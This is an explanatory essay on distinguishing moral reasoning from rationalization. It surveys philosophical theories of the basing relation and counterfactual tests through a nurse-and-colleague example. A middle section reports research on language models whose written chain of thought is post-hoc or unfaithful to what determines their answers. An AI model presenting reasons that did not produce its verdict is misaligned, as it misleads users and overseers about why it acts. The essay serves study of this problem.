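# How to tell genuine moral reasoning from rationalization

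## What is being judged: a verdict, the reasons given for it, and rationalization

Most people who make a moral judgment can give reasons for it when asked. Sometimes those reasons led them to the judgment and are why they still hold it. Sometimes the judgment came from self-interest, habit or dislike of the person concerned, and they came up with reasons afterwards that made it look justified. Psychologists and philosophers call the second case rationalization, and the word has had roughly that meaning at least since the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones wrote about it in 1908. A person may give their reasons in exactly the same words in both cases.

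The difficulty now also arises with language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of text. A language model will answer a moral question and give reasons, and the reader has to decide whether the answer depends on those reasons at all.

### One case and three questions about it

A nurse asks a colleague whether to tell a patient's daughter the diagnosis. The colleague replies, "No, because the patient asked us to keep it private." The colleague knows that a hospital rule also forbids telling her, but does not mention it. The "no" is the verdict, the moral judgment someone reaches about a case. The patient's request is the cited reason, the consideration someone gives to support their verdict. The rule makes the case harder to judge, because someone who cared nothing for the patient's wishes would also say "no" in order to follow it.

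The request is a good reason to keep quiet, even if nobody on the ward has heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls this kind of reason a normative reason, which is, in the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way.

The colleague may not have this reason, because the patient may have spoken only to the night doctor. If so, the request still counts against telling the daughter, but the colleague can't use it, and if she cites it she is guessing.

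She can have a good reason for her verdict and still not hold the verdict for that reason. Suppose she heard the patient's request and agrees that it settles the matter, but her actual reason for saying no is that she is afraid of a reprimand under the hospital rule.

Epistemologists make the same distinction for beliefs in general. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, separate having justification to believe something, which is possible without believing it, from justifiedly believing it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a belief merely justifiable when the person has sufficient reasons for it but has made no appropriate connection between them and the belief. The missing connection is the basing relation, which holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

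The vocabulary for reasons is less settled. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry contrasts justifying reasons, which people appeal to when they justify an action or attitude, with explanatory reasons, which they appeal to when they explain one. The current entry uses "motivating reason" for a reason that guides someone's action, and recent authors tend to distinguish this from whatever else explains the action. For example, fear of a reprimand is the frightened colleague's motivating reason, whereas a sleepless night might help explain her verdict without being her reason for it.

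Whether someone is reasoning or rationalizing depends only on whether she holds the verdict for the reason she cites, not on how good her argument is. The frightened colleague has a sound argument but uses it to rationalize. Another colleague, who mixes up two patients and says no because of a request from the man in the next bed, starts from a false premise but is still reasoning.

How a colleague came by a sound argument matters to anyone who will rely on that colleague again. It seems not to matter to a nurse who only wants to know what to do tonight, because she can weigh the patient's request herself. Similarly, it does no harm if the structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, as long as the chemist can defend it afterwards. Fear of a reprimand and respect for the patient lead to the same answer here, but they would lead to different answers on a ward where no rule covers the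 case, or where the rule forbids telling a daughter even though the patient wants her to know.

### What counts as rationalization

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, a person rationalizes when she favors a conclusion because of a factor, such as self-interest, that has little bearing on whether the conclusion is justified, and that factor then biases her search for justifications and her assessment of the ones she finds.

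In the standard example in the 2016 manuscript of the chapter, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices, and tells herself that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that last week's papers were wet anyway. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Because she wants the $20, she favors the conclusion that she may keep it and readily accepts weak excuses for doing so.

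Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that people who rationalize must accept, at least for the moment, that their reasons support their conclusion, so someone who knowingly offers a false justification is lying, not rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not object to looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion. For example, someone who hears that an ice cream manufacturers' group has published a study finding that ice cream adds three years to life will reasonably expect a flaw and look for it.

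Schwitzgebel had tried other definitions before this one. In 2015 he proposed that a person rationalizes when four conditions hold: she believes something; she tries to justify it explicitly, so that the belief will appear rational to herself or others; in doing so she comes to accept one or more justifications as her rational grounds; and the causes of her belief are very different from those grounds. The mismatch between causes and grounds is enough, without any distorting factor. In 2007 he had favored what he called a predetermination account, in which a judgment that an act is permissible is a rationalization if non-moral considerations influenced the reasoner so that the process was bound to end in that judgment, largely regardless of the quality of the reasons.

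All three definitions cover Dana. The frightened colleague, as described, meets the four clauses, and she fits the predetermination account if we extend it to judgments that an act is wrong. She fits Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition only if her fear also shaped her search for a reason or made her less critical of the one she found.

The definitions disagree more sharply about a nurse with thirty years' experience who immediately feels that she should not tell, and only then thinks of the patient's request. Suppose her experience has made the feeling reliable and she has good grounds to trust it. She is rationalizing by the four clauses as long as the feeling, and not the request, sustains her verdict. She is not rationalizing for Schwitzgebel and Ellis, since justified trust in an intuition is not a distorting factor. Nor is she rationalizing on the predetermination account, if her feeling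 responds to what matters morally. If the request later becomes what sustains her verdict, she is no longer rationalizing by the four clauses either. A biased thinker can stop rationalizing through a similar change, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting. Someone starts from prejudice, happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, and from then on holds the view because of them.

A revolutionary whom Schwitzgebel imagined in 2007 is the opposite case. The man sincerely wants to reject any act that is wrong, but he is so enchanted by the revolution that he will endorse almost anything done for it. If a poor argument really is what convinces him, his grounds match the causes of his verdict, so he is not rationalizing under the four clauses. He is rationalizing under the predetermination account, and also by Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, because his enthusiasm biased his assessment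 of the argument. Merely hoping for an answer does not count as rationalizing on the predetermination account. Someone who would like to hear that he may ask a co-worker out is not rationalizing if he would have reached the opposite conclusion had it been wrong to ask.

None of these definitions requires a selfish motive. Schwitzgebel and Ellis list racial bias, loyalty to the home team and attachment to what one said yesterday among the possible distorting factors, and another of their characters, Mitchell, rejects Kant's arguments because he loathes Kant's prose. Some papers use the word more narrowly. *Rationalization as performative pretense* deals with biased self-justification, as when people excuse cheating by saying that everyone does it. *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (2020) covers how people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of a conflict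 between what they think and what they have done, and treats these changes as protecting the self-concept against evidence of incompetence or immorality. The clinical definition, "reassuring or self-serving but incorrect explanations", is close to these, but *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms* allows that the hidden motive may be a caring or loving feeling that the person finds uncomfortable. Requiring self-interest would also settle by definition whether language models can rationalize, since it is far from clear that they have interests to serve.

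The mismatch between reasons and causes is the part of the four clauses that carries over best from people to programs. So rationalization here means justifying a verdict by reasons that neither produced nor sustain it, while presenting them as its grounds. This wide definition includes the experienced nurse, so the label does not yet imply blame. It also includes the liar, which seems acceptable where nobody can check sincerity. It leaves out the revolutionary whom a bad argument really did convince. Something is wrong with his thinking, but comparing his reasons with the causes of his verdict will not reveal it.

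Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalization can be useful. In his view, instincts, habits and social norms carry information that explicit reasoning lacks, and when we invent reasons for what they made us do, we put that information into a form that later reasoning can use. His example is an infant who pulls back from a high edge by instinct and may then conclude that heights are dangerous. That belief is true, even though it isn't why the infant pulled back.

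Ellis and Schwitzgebel, in a reply printed with Cushman's article, point out that rationalization makes it harder for the other person in a conversation to change the speaker's mind. When the cited reason is the real one, the other person can show that the conclusion is false or unsupported, that the reason is false or unsupported, or that the reason does not support the conclusion. A rationalizer who loses the reason just looks for another, as people seem to do in the contested experiments on moral dumbfounding, where many keep their verdict after running out of reasons for it. If the nurse reports that the patient has changed her mind, and the colleague immediately says that the daughter is too upset to hear the news, the nurse has some evidence that the colleague's earlier reason was not the real one.

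### Three criteria

Philosophers have proposed three criteria that could distinguish the colleague who reasons from the one who rationalizes. The first is the basing relation, on which a verdict is reasoned if the person holds it for the reason she cites. On causal accounts, this means that the reason produces or sustains the verdict in the right way. The second is counterfactual dependence, on which the verdict is reasoned if it would have been different without that reason. The third is reasons-responsiveness, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in their work on moral responsibility. On this criterion, the verdict is reasoned if the process behind it can recognise reasons and change with them. The hospital rule can make the first two criteria conflict, because a colleague who says no entirely out of respect for the patient's request might have said no without that request.

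### Why the question arises for a language model

Suppose the nurse types her question into a language model and gets back the colleague's words. The model acquired that verdict in training, not from a line of code a programmer wrote. Training has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The text probably includes nursing codes, court rulings, novels and arguments on internet forums. A model that becomes good at prediction therefore picks up what people tend to conclude about medical confidentiality and what they tend to say in defence of those conclusions.

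A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it has been post-trained. Developers typically train it first on sample answers and then on preferences. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Some developers also write down principles, such as respecting people's privacy, and have a model criticise and rank answers by them to produce more training data. Post-training may affect what a model does as well as what it says. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) claims in its subtitle that post-training decides whether language models act on their own moral judgment.

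A comparison of this kind usually rewards a whole answer, both the "no" and the reason given for it. Two answers can be word for word the same even if the patient's request helped to produce the "no" in one, while in the other it appears only because such reasons usually follow a "no" about confidentiality. A rater has no basis for preferring either, so the preference alone does not push the model toward holding the verdict for the reason it states. The frightened colleague poses the same problem, except that one can at least guess at her hidden motive.

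Many models now write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a verdict. This reasoning can affect the answer, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, but it may not do so in the way it appears to. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that determines the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which something has already determined the answer before the chain of thought begins. In its experiments, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, could recover the final answer before the model had written any reasoning.

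A model that gives its answer before its reasons is not necessarily rationalizing, and neither is a person. If the nurse's question mentions the patient's request, the model may have taken the request into account while processing the question, and a chain of thought that mentions it afterward would be a late but correct report. The colleague's answer, "No, because the patient asked us to keep it private", also gives the verdict first. A model that writes from left to right cannot have produced the "no" from the words after it, but it may well have produced it from the request. Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict and whether the verdict depends on the facts of the case therefore need separate tests.

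Written reasoning sometimes changes a model's choices. *Principled Under Pressure* tested Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, whose actions had departed from their own moral judgments. Models that first wrote about what was at stake moved back toward their judgments, and moved further than models that first did a non-moral task of the same length. On OLMo-3, where a length limit cut the reasoning short, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect. The moral content of the reasoning therefore affects what the model does, beyond any effect of its length. The result does not show that the models chose as they did for the particular reasons they wrote down.

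*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) starts from the concern that a model's moral justifications can be fluent without any causal connection to its output. It also raises the possibility that "post-conventional" language is a surface effect of alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want. Post-conventional language is the vocabulary of universal principle, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed at the top of his scale of moral development. A model that had only learned this language would give the nurse the same dignified sentence about the patient's autonomy whether or not the patient's request had determined its verdict.

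## Which reason a verdict rests on: theories of the basing relation

### Having a good reason and believing for it

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She ignores them and tosses a coin, with heads meaning guilty. It lands heads, so she believes he is guilty. Her belief is true and she has plenty of evidence for it, but she does not base it on that evidence, so she is in effect guessing.

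The juror is an easy case, because a coin is obviously not evidence. *Basing is Conjuring* (Neta 2015) describes someone with two good reasons for the same belief. So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs like that are typically Chinese Cresteds, just as her friend Adede calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun might believe that it is one because of what she recalls, because of what Adede said, or because of both. The nurse's colleague is in the same position, since she knows about both the patient's request and the hospital rule. The nurse can't tell just from what her colleague knows which of the two the colleague's "no" rests on.

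Most theories of basing are about beliefs, and the colleague's verdict can count as the belief that the daughter should not be told. Treating it as a decision instead would make little difference, because Neta later applied the same relation to intentions, resentments and decisions in *The Basing Relation* (2019).

### Causal theories

The natural proposal is that a person holds a belief for a reason when the reason causes the belief. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, point out that our reasons are why we hold our beliefs and also what we cite when someone challenges them. Strictly, the cause is something in the reasoner's mind. The colleague who mixed up two patients has a false belief about a request, and that belief can still cause her "no". *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the field, explains that philosophers disagree about whether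 to call the belief the reason or to keep the word for what she believes. Causal theorists can accept either usage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out a more exact definition, which the epistemologist Paul Moser proposed in 1989. On his account, a person's belief rests on a reason that justifies it when her accepting the reason and her associating it with the belief causally sustain the belief in a "nondeviant" manner. To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that the reason supports the belief, though she need not have put this into words. That awareness must also have left her disposed to think of the reason if she focused only on her evidence.

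By this definition, the frightened colleague does not base her "no" on the patient's request. She accepts that the patient asked for privacy and sees that this supports keeping quiet, but her fear of a reprimand sustains the verdict. She still satisfies the association condition, so she will think of the request as soon as the nurse asks for her evidence, just as a sincere colleague would. Her readiness to name it therefore does not help tell the two apart.

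Korcz objects that the association condition is too strong. Suppose a bar shows its customers subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels, and some customers come to believe it. If a customer responds reliably to such messages, Korcz thinks we might plausibly say that he knows the bar sells hot pretzels, and so that his belief is based on the messages, although he was never aware of them.

Bondy and Carter distinguish a history version of the causal theory, on which a belief rests on any reason that helped to produce it, from a sustaining version, on which it rests on whatever keeps the person believing it now.

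Forgotten evidence favors the history version. Alvin Goldman observed that people can be justified in believing things whose grounds they have forgotten. For example, most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. A colleague who heard the patient's request on Monday may remember by Friday only that the daughter is not to know. On the history version, her verdict still rests on the request. On the sustaining version it can't, because she no longer has that reason. It may instead rest on her confidence that she settled the question properly on Monday, together with her knowledge that such confidence has been reliable in the past.

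Cases in which a person's reasons change favor the sustaining version. Suppose the patient withdraws the request, and the colleague keeps saying no only because of the hospital rule. If she still cites the request, she misleads the nurse, even though the request originally produced her verdict. *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the history version because people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones. Defenders of the history version can add the condition that a reason stops counting once the person has rejected it, and Bondy and Carter include such a condition when they state the view.

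### When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

Moser uses the word "nondeviant" to deal with a problem that the philosopher Alvin Plantinga illustrated with an example. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his cup of tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia is part of the cause of his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

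The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose the patient's request reminds a colleague of her father's last illness and upsets her so badly that for the next hour every proposal seems wrong to her. The nurse proposes telling the daughter, and the colleague says no. The request caused her verdict, and without it she might have said yes. But if the nurse had proposed keeping the secret, the colleague would have thought that was wrong too. When she says "because the patient asked us to keep it private", she names a cause of her verdict that is not her reason for it.

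A theory that requires the reason to cause the belief in the right way must also explain what the right way is. Bondy and Carter compare the requirement alone to defining knowledge as true belief that is not true by accident, which is correct but leaves open what counts as an accident. The causal chain from reason to belief can go wrong through strong emotion, wishful thinking, wandering thoughts or a brain malfunction, so a list of exceptions would probably never be complete.

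Turri's repair is to require that when a reason causes a belief, it does so in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, meaning her habits or dispositions to form or keep beliefs in certain circumstances. He compares a microwave that boils a cup of water in the normal way with one that malfunctions, sparks and starts a fire that boils the water. Only the first manifests its power to heat things by boiling the water. Similarly, the man with the scalded leg has a trait of believing that he is in pain when he is, but no trait that connects seeing Sylvia with having a sore leg. A colleague who normally gives weight to what patients ask for manifests that habit when the request leads her to say no.

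This handles the upset colleague if her reaction was a one-off. But if she reacts like this whenever something upsets her, she has a settled disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, and that seems to be a cognitive trait by Turri's definition. *Epistemic Reasons II* raises a similar difficulty about a person who believes that a consideration has no connection to the belief it triggers in her. The triggering may still belong to her flawed cognitive character, but it is hard to accept that the consideration is her reason.

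Ru Ye's repair, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, is that a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that it supports the belief. The request leads the colleague to say no because she thinks a patient's wish for privacy counts against telling. The man who saw Sylvia fails Ye's condition because he never thought that seeing her was evidence about his leg. The upset colleague may well think that the request supports her verdict, but that belief is not why the request led to it, so she fails too.

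Ye's account does better here than Turri's, but a deviant causal chain can still run through a person's belief about the importance of her reason. A colleague might believe that requests for privacy settle such matters, and this belief might make her so anxious about them that the request throws her into the state in which everything strikes her as wrong. The request causes her "no", and her belief about its importance explains why it does. She meets Ye's condition, but it still seems wrong to say that she judged on the basis of the request. Kevin McCain avoids long chains by counting only direct causes, but he defines causes by what would change under an intervention, which brings his theory closer to the criterion of counterfactual dependence.

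### The superstitious lawyer

All these repairs assume that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. Keith Lehrer challenged this assumption in 1971 with a case that philosophers still debate.

A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and when he consults them, they indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He believes it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognises that it does. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Only his faith in the cards can overcome that desire. Without it, he would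 doubt that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, despite the proof.

Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and that the argument gives him this knowledge although it "does not even potentially explain his belief". If he is right, the case is a problem for causal theories. Knowledge requires a belief that rests on a good reason, and the argument is the lawyer's only good reason. So his belief would have to rest on the argument, which neither produced nor sustains it.

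Goldman found the example unconvincing. When he clearly imagined that the lawyer's belief came solely from the cards, he wrote, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". Korcz reports Robert Audi's reasons for the same conclusion. If the cards had pointed the other way, the lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty. He would have believed his client innocent even if the client had been guilty, and he would have accepted other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had indicated them.

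Korcz replies that Audi's points depend on the cards being unreliable, and that we can suppose that they are perfectly reliable and that the lawyer knows it. This answers Audi but weakens the example, because a lawyer who knows that his cards are reliable has a good reason to believe what they indicate. We can then grant that he knows his client is innocent without supposing that his belief rests on the argument.

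Audi also charged that the lawyer is merely rationalizing. Korcz answers that the lawyer could be but need not be, since he may have no doubts about the argument and no dissatisfaction with his original reasons. But people who rationalize are often quite satisfied with their arguments. Korcz takes the lawyer's sincere recognition of the argument to indicate that his belief rests on it, "given that the lawyer is not rationalizing his belief". This assumes an answer to the question we wanted a theory of basing to settle, whether he is rationalizing.

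People may disagree about the case partly because they imagine different lawyers. *Epistemic Reasons II* points out that Lehrer needs the argument to make no difference at all to whether the lawyer holds his belief. Readers can easily picture a lawyer whose confidence depends slightly on the proof, and credit him with knowledge for that reason. They can also easily be impressed that he can now prove his client's innocence in court, but the jurors who hear the proof can come to know that the client is innocent even if the lawyer doesn't.

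A similar case could arise on the ward. A colleague first says no because she fears a reprimand. Later she thinks it over and sees that the patient's request settles the question. But the daughter is in tears, and without the fear the colleague would give way and persuade herself that telling was right. If Lehrer is right about the lawyer, her verdict now rests on the request, and she is no longer rationalizing when she cites it. If Goldman is right, her verdict still rests on the fear.

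Both sides can accept what Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting, but they disagree about what it requires. Causal theorists require that the good reason come to help sustain the verdict. If Lehrer is right, seeing that the reason is good can be enough. Anyone who has to rely on the colleague again should probably prefer the causal answer. On a ward where fear of the management favors telling the daughter, the colleague would still see that the request settles the matter, but she would probably tell the daughter anyway.

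Marshall Swain tried to keep both Lehrer's judgment and a broadly causal theory. On his view, a belief can be based on a reason that caused it or on one that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing, so basing depends partly on counterfactuals.

### Doxastic theories and Korcz's two routes

Other philosophers concluded from the lawyer example that basing depends on what a person believes about her reasons. They call their theories doxastic, from the Greek for belief, and call a belief about one's own reasons a meta-belief. On some versions, a person's belief can rest on a reason only if she has the meta-belief that the reason is a good one, while on others having that meta-belief is enough.

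Joseph Tolliver's 1982 theory is of the second kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs it, a person bases a belief on a reason if she accepts both, takes the truth of the reason to be evidence for the belief, and would respond to the reason in a certain way if she were learning it for the first time. Roughly, she would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she currently estimates.

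The condition about confidence establishes which belief rests on the other. Suppose a physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. Each figure can be calculated from the other, so she regards each as evidence for the other. But her belief about the time rests on her belief about the length, not the other way around. Learning the time gives her no new confidence in the length, because she derived the time from it. The condition would also exclude a colleague who is certain that the daughter must not be told, infers that the patient must have asked for privacy, and then cites the patient's request.

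By Tolliver's conditions, the frightened colleague's verdict rests on the patient's request. She believes that the patient asked, she takes this as evidence that the daughter should not be told, and hearing of the request for the first time would presumably make her more confident. Her fear has no bearing on whether she meets the conditions. The causal theories allow us to call her a rationalizer, but doing so means rejecting Tolliver's theory.

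Several objections suggest we should reject the doxastic theory in any case. Young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. A four-year-old can think it wrong to open her brother's box because he told her not to, without having views about what supports what. A doxastic theorist can reply that some awareness of the connection is enough, even without the concept. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ye makes this reply in defense of her own theory, and adds that without even such awareness, we could not tell the case from a deviant causal chain. The reply does not help with unconscious reasons. If a belief can rest on a reason the person does not know she has, she will have no meta-belief about that reason.

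The other objections concern people who have the meta-belief but don't base their beliefs on the reason in question. Ezekiel belongs to a religious cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be very odd to conclude that all his other beliefs, including his belief about what he had for breakfast, now rest on his belief in God. Bondy and Carter report Turri's objection that a person can think a reason is good and still decide not to base her belief on it. Turri's juror could be such a person, if she knows how good her evidence is and goes by the coin anyway.

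In 2000, Korcz proposed a theory on which a belief can rest on a reason in either of two ways. A belief rests on a reason causally if the reason produces or sustains it, the person has not rejected the reason, and every link in the causal chain is a belief, a reason (including perceptions and sensations) or an inference. Plantinga's example fails the last condition because dropping a cup is none of these things. Korcz concedes that it is hard to specify exactly which events belong to a person's thinking.

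On the reflective route, a belief rests on a reason if the person is aware that it is a good reason and has no contrary belief about it. That awareness must also come from the reason and the belief, through a chain that would pass the causal test. Ezekiel doesn't meet this second requirement because his belief that his reason is a good one comes from Exidor. The lawyer does, because he sees that the argument is good by working through it.

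Critics object that the theory is ad hoc, because basing looks like a single relation but Korcz joins two different conditions with an "or". He anticipated this charge in his 1997 survey, where he described the remaining challenge as showing that an account of this kind is "not utterly ad hoc". The defense is that basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of what the reason supports, and that people can do this either by letting the reason move them or by reflecting on it. On a purely causal theory, a person's careful judgment that a reason is good would make no difference to whether her belief rests on it.

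That explains why someone might want both routes, but the reflective one seems too easy to satisfy if the aim is to tell reasoning from rationalization. The frightened colleague satisfies it if she has thought about the request and seen that it supports her verdict. So would almost anyone clever enough to find a good argument for what they already wanted to think. Rationalization would then be largely limited to people who pick bad arguments or don't understand the good ones.

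### Taking a reason to support a conclusion

Philosophers of inference debate a closely related requirement. Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it and draw the conclusion because of this. Without this "taking" condition, he argues, inference would be indistinguishable from one thought regularly causing another. The upset colleague illustrates the difference, because the request causes her verdict but she does not infer the verdict from it.

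Taking is hard to explain. Suppose the colleague takes the request to support her verdict by accepting a rule that if a patient asks for privacy, one should keep quiet. To apply the rule, she has to see that the patient asked for privacy and conclude that she should keep quiet. But that is another inference, so it seems to need another rule. Boghossian avoids the regress by treating rule-following as something we cannot analyse further. *Epistemic Reasons II* proposes instead that a person treats one thing as a reason for another when she exercises a competence in moving from the one to the other, much as speakers exercise a competence in grammar without stating its rules. This account has to leave competence unanalysed, but it has the advantage of allowing that a four-year-old can treat her brother's words as a reason without having the concept of a reason.

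Some philosophers reject the taking condition. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) describe two such views in *How LLMs Might Think*, where they themselves claim that language models at most associate one thought with another. On the first view, a transition between thoughts is an inference if it follows a formal rule built into the mind, even if the thinker has no attitude toward the rule. On the second, the simplest inferences are judgments of similarity, as when lions learn that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack.

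The nurse with thirty years' experience feels at once that the daughter should not be told. Boghossian regards the paradigm inferences as conscious and voluntary, so the nurse's judgment is not one of them. It may still rest on reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* allows a belief to rest on a reason without inference, through a process that the person does not herself perform. Someone who looks at a square sees that it is square without inferring it, and her belief still rests on how the thing looks. If the patient's manner and the daughter's questions affect the nurse in this way, her verdict may rest on them even though she could not list them.

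Neta's 2019 article divides theories of basing along similar lines. Dispositionalists hold that to base a belief or decision on something is to manifest a disposition to respond to it in that way. Representationalists hold that it is to represent the thing as justifying the belief or decision. According to *Epistemic Reasons II*, which summarises an earlier draft, Neta's own view is that a person treats something as a reason when she points to an explanatory connection in her own mind and thinks of it as a justifying one. On this view, the frightened colleague could think of the request as justifying her "no", but the reprimand is what actually explains it, and she would hardly point to that as her justification.

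### What an observer would have to find out

The nurse can't see any of this from the colleague's answer, and what she should look for depends on the theory. If the history version is right, she needs to know how the colleague arrived at the verdict, which may be impossible to find out a week later. If the sustaining version is right, she needs to know what sustains the verdict now, and the colleague's account of how she first decided is only indirect evidence. To apply Turri's condition, she would have to watch the colleague over many cases, since a single answer can't show whether it came from a habit. To apply Ye's, she would also have to find out why the request affects the colleague as it does.

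On a doxastic theory, the nurse could mostly ask her colleague. If the colleague is honest and understands that the request is a good reason, her answer settles whether the verdict rests on it. On Korcz's theory, it is easy to show that the verdict rests on the request but hard to show that it does not, because that requires ruling out both routes. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) mentions two further accounts, which point in opposite directions. On the dispositional account, the nurse should find out whether the colleague would revise her verdict if she lost the reason. On the other, basing depends on how the colleague would defend her verdict if asked.

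The more a theory lets an observer rely on what people say about their reasons, the more it matters whether they can be wrong about them. Korcz's example of Wiley suggests that they can. Wiley has read books about roadrunners, watched films of them and visited them at the zoo, so he has their image firmly in mind. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He knows that a small blur there is probably a roadrunner, and on that basis he reasonably comes to believe that he saw one. But he thinks he saw the bird clearly, and if asked for his reason, he would sincerely describe a clear view that he never had.

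Jonathan Schaffer (2010) argued that this kind of error could affect any belief. Unlike Descartes' demon, which might make a person's beliefs false, Schaffer's "debasing demon" leaves them true but makes her form them by guesswork or wishful thinking, and then makes it seem to her that she formed them on good evidence. His argument needs three premises: that knowledge requires a belief properly based on the evidence, that any belief can be formed on an improper basis, and that an improperly based belief can always seem afterwards to have had a proper basis. Schaffer's demon could make even her belief that she exists a guess, although Descartes' demon could not make that belief false.

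Bondy and Carter reply that the demon is impossible on any plausible theory of basing. Suppose it makes someone believe something because of a bad reason, and later makes her think she believes it for a good one. If a meta-belief is sufficient for basing, her belief now rests on the good reason. If a meta-belief is necessary, her belief does not rest on the bad reason, because she does not think that reason is any good. On a causal theory with Turri's condition, the bad reason is only a deviant cause, because the demon's meddling manifests none of her cognitive traits. In *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015), Conee accepts that the demon is possible but denies that it strengthens the case for skepticism. In *On Being Debased* (2025), Raleigh offers another way to resist the skeptical conclusion.

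The argument against the demon leaves room for ordinary mistakes about one's grounds. If a person habitually believes what she would like to be true, her wishful thinking is one of her own traits. Turri's account therefore does not exclude the wish as a basis for her belief in the way it excludes the demon's meddling, and she may sincerely cite something else as her reason.

Bondy and Carter also consider closing the gap between a person's reasons and what she says they are. They follow Adam Leite, who compares giving one's reasons to achieving checkmate rather than to reporting a win. Leite holds that a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person sincerely declares that reason as hers. Bondy and Carter find it easier to accept a weaker principle, that a sincere declaration is sufficient but not necessary for basing. *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification*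 similarly links basing to a person's commitments, and hence to the activity of justifying her beliefs.

This principle has some plausibility, since a colleague who says "because the patient asked us" has committed herself to defending that reason. But it also implies, awkwardly, that Dana's belief that she may keep the newspaper seller's $20 would rest on her excuse about him as soon as she sincerely offered it, so nobody could rationalize without lying.

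## Whether the verdict would change without the cited reason

The nurse can't observe which reason her colleague's "no" depends on, but she can ask what the colleague would have said if the patient had never asked for privacy. Under the criterion of counterfactual dependence, a verdict depends on the cited reason if removing that reason, and keeping everything else the same, would change the verdict. The colleague's "no" depended on the patient's request if she would otherwise have agreed to tell the daughter, but not if she would have refused anyway.

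We have to remove the colleague's belief that the patient asked for privacy, not the request itself, because she may be wrong about what the patient said. Removing the request could also change too much else. If the patient had never asked for privacy, the nurse might have told the daughter, and then nobody would have consulted the colleague. So we have to imagine that the colleague lacks the belief but otherwise knows, wants and fears the same things.

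The test gives the right answer in easy cases. On a ward with no rule about confidentiality, a colleague who says no purely out of respect for the request would change her answer if no one had made the request. The frightened colleague would still say no, because she would still be afraid of a reprimand.

### Where the simple test goes wrong

Suppose a colleague takes both the request and the hospital rule seriously, and either would be enough to make her say no. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the corner legs or the middle one alone. If we remove either the request or the rule, the other is still enough for her to say no, so by the simple test her verdict depends on neither, although it seems to rest on both. This is probably common in moral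 matters, because institutions tend to write rules against things that people already have good reason not to do.

A second sufficient factor can mislead us even if it plays no part in the verdict. A colleague might hear the request and say no at once, without thinking of the rule. If there had been no request, she would have remembered the rule and said no because of it. The rule is a backup cause, which did not produce the verdict but would have done so if the actual cause had been missing. The simple test gives the same result for her as for the frightened colleague, since both would have said no without the request. If the nurse asks, "Would you have said no anyway?" and gets an honest yes, she learns that something else would have been enough, but not that the request had no effect.

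The test can also err in the opposite direction. The colleague who was so upset by the request that every proposal seemed wrong would pass the test, although the request acted only as an emotional cue. We could detect this by changing the request instead of removing it. If the patient had asked the staff to tell his daughter everything, and this had upset the colleague just as much, she would still have rejected the nurse's proposal to tell the daughter.

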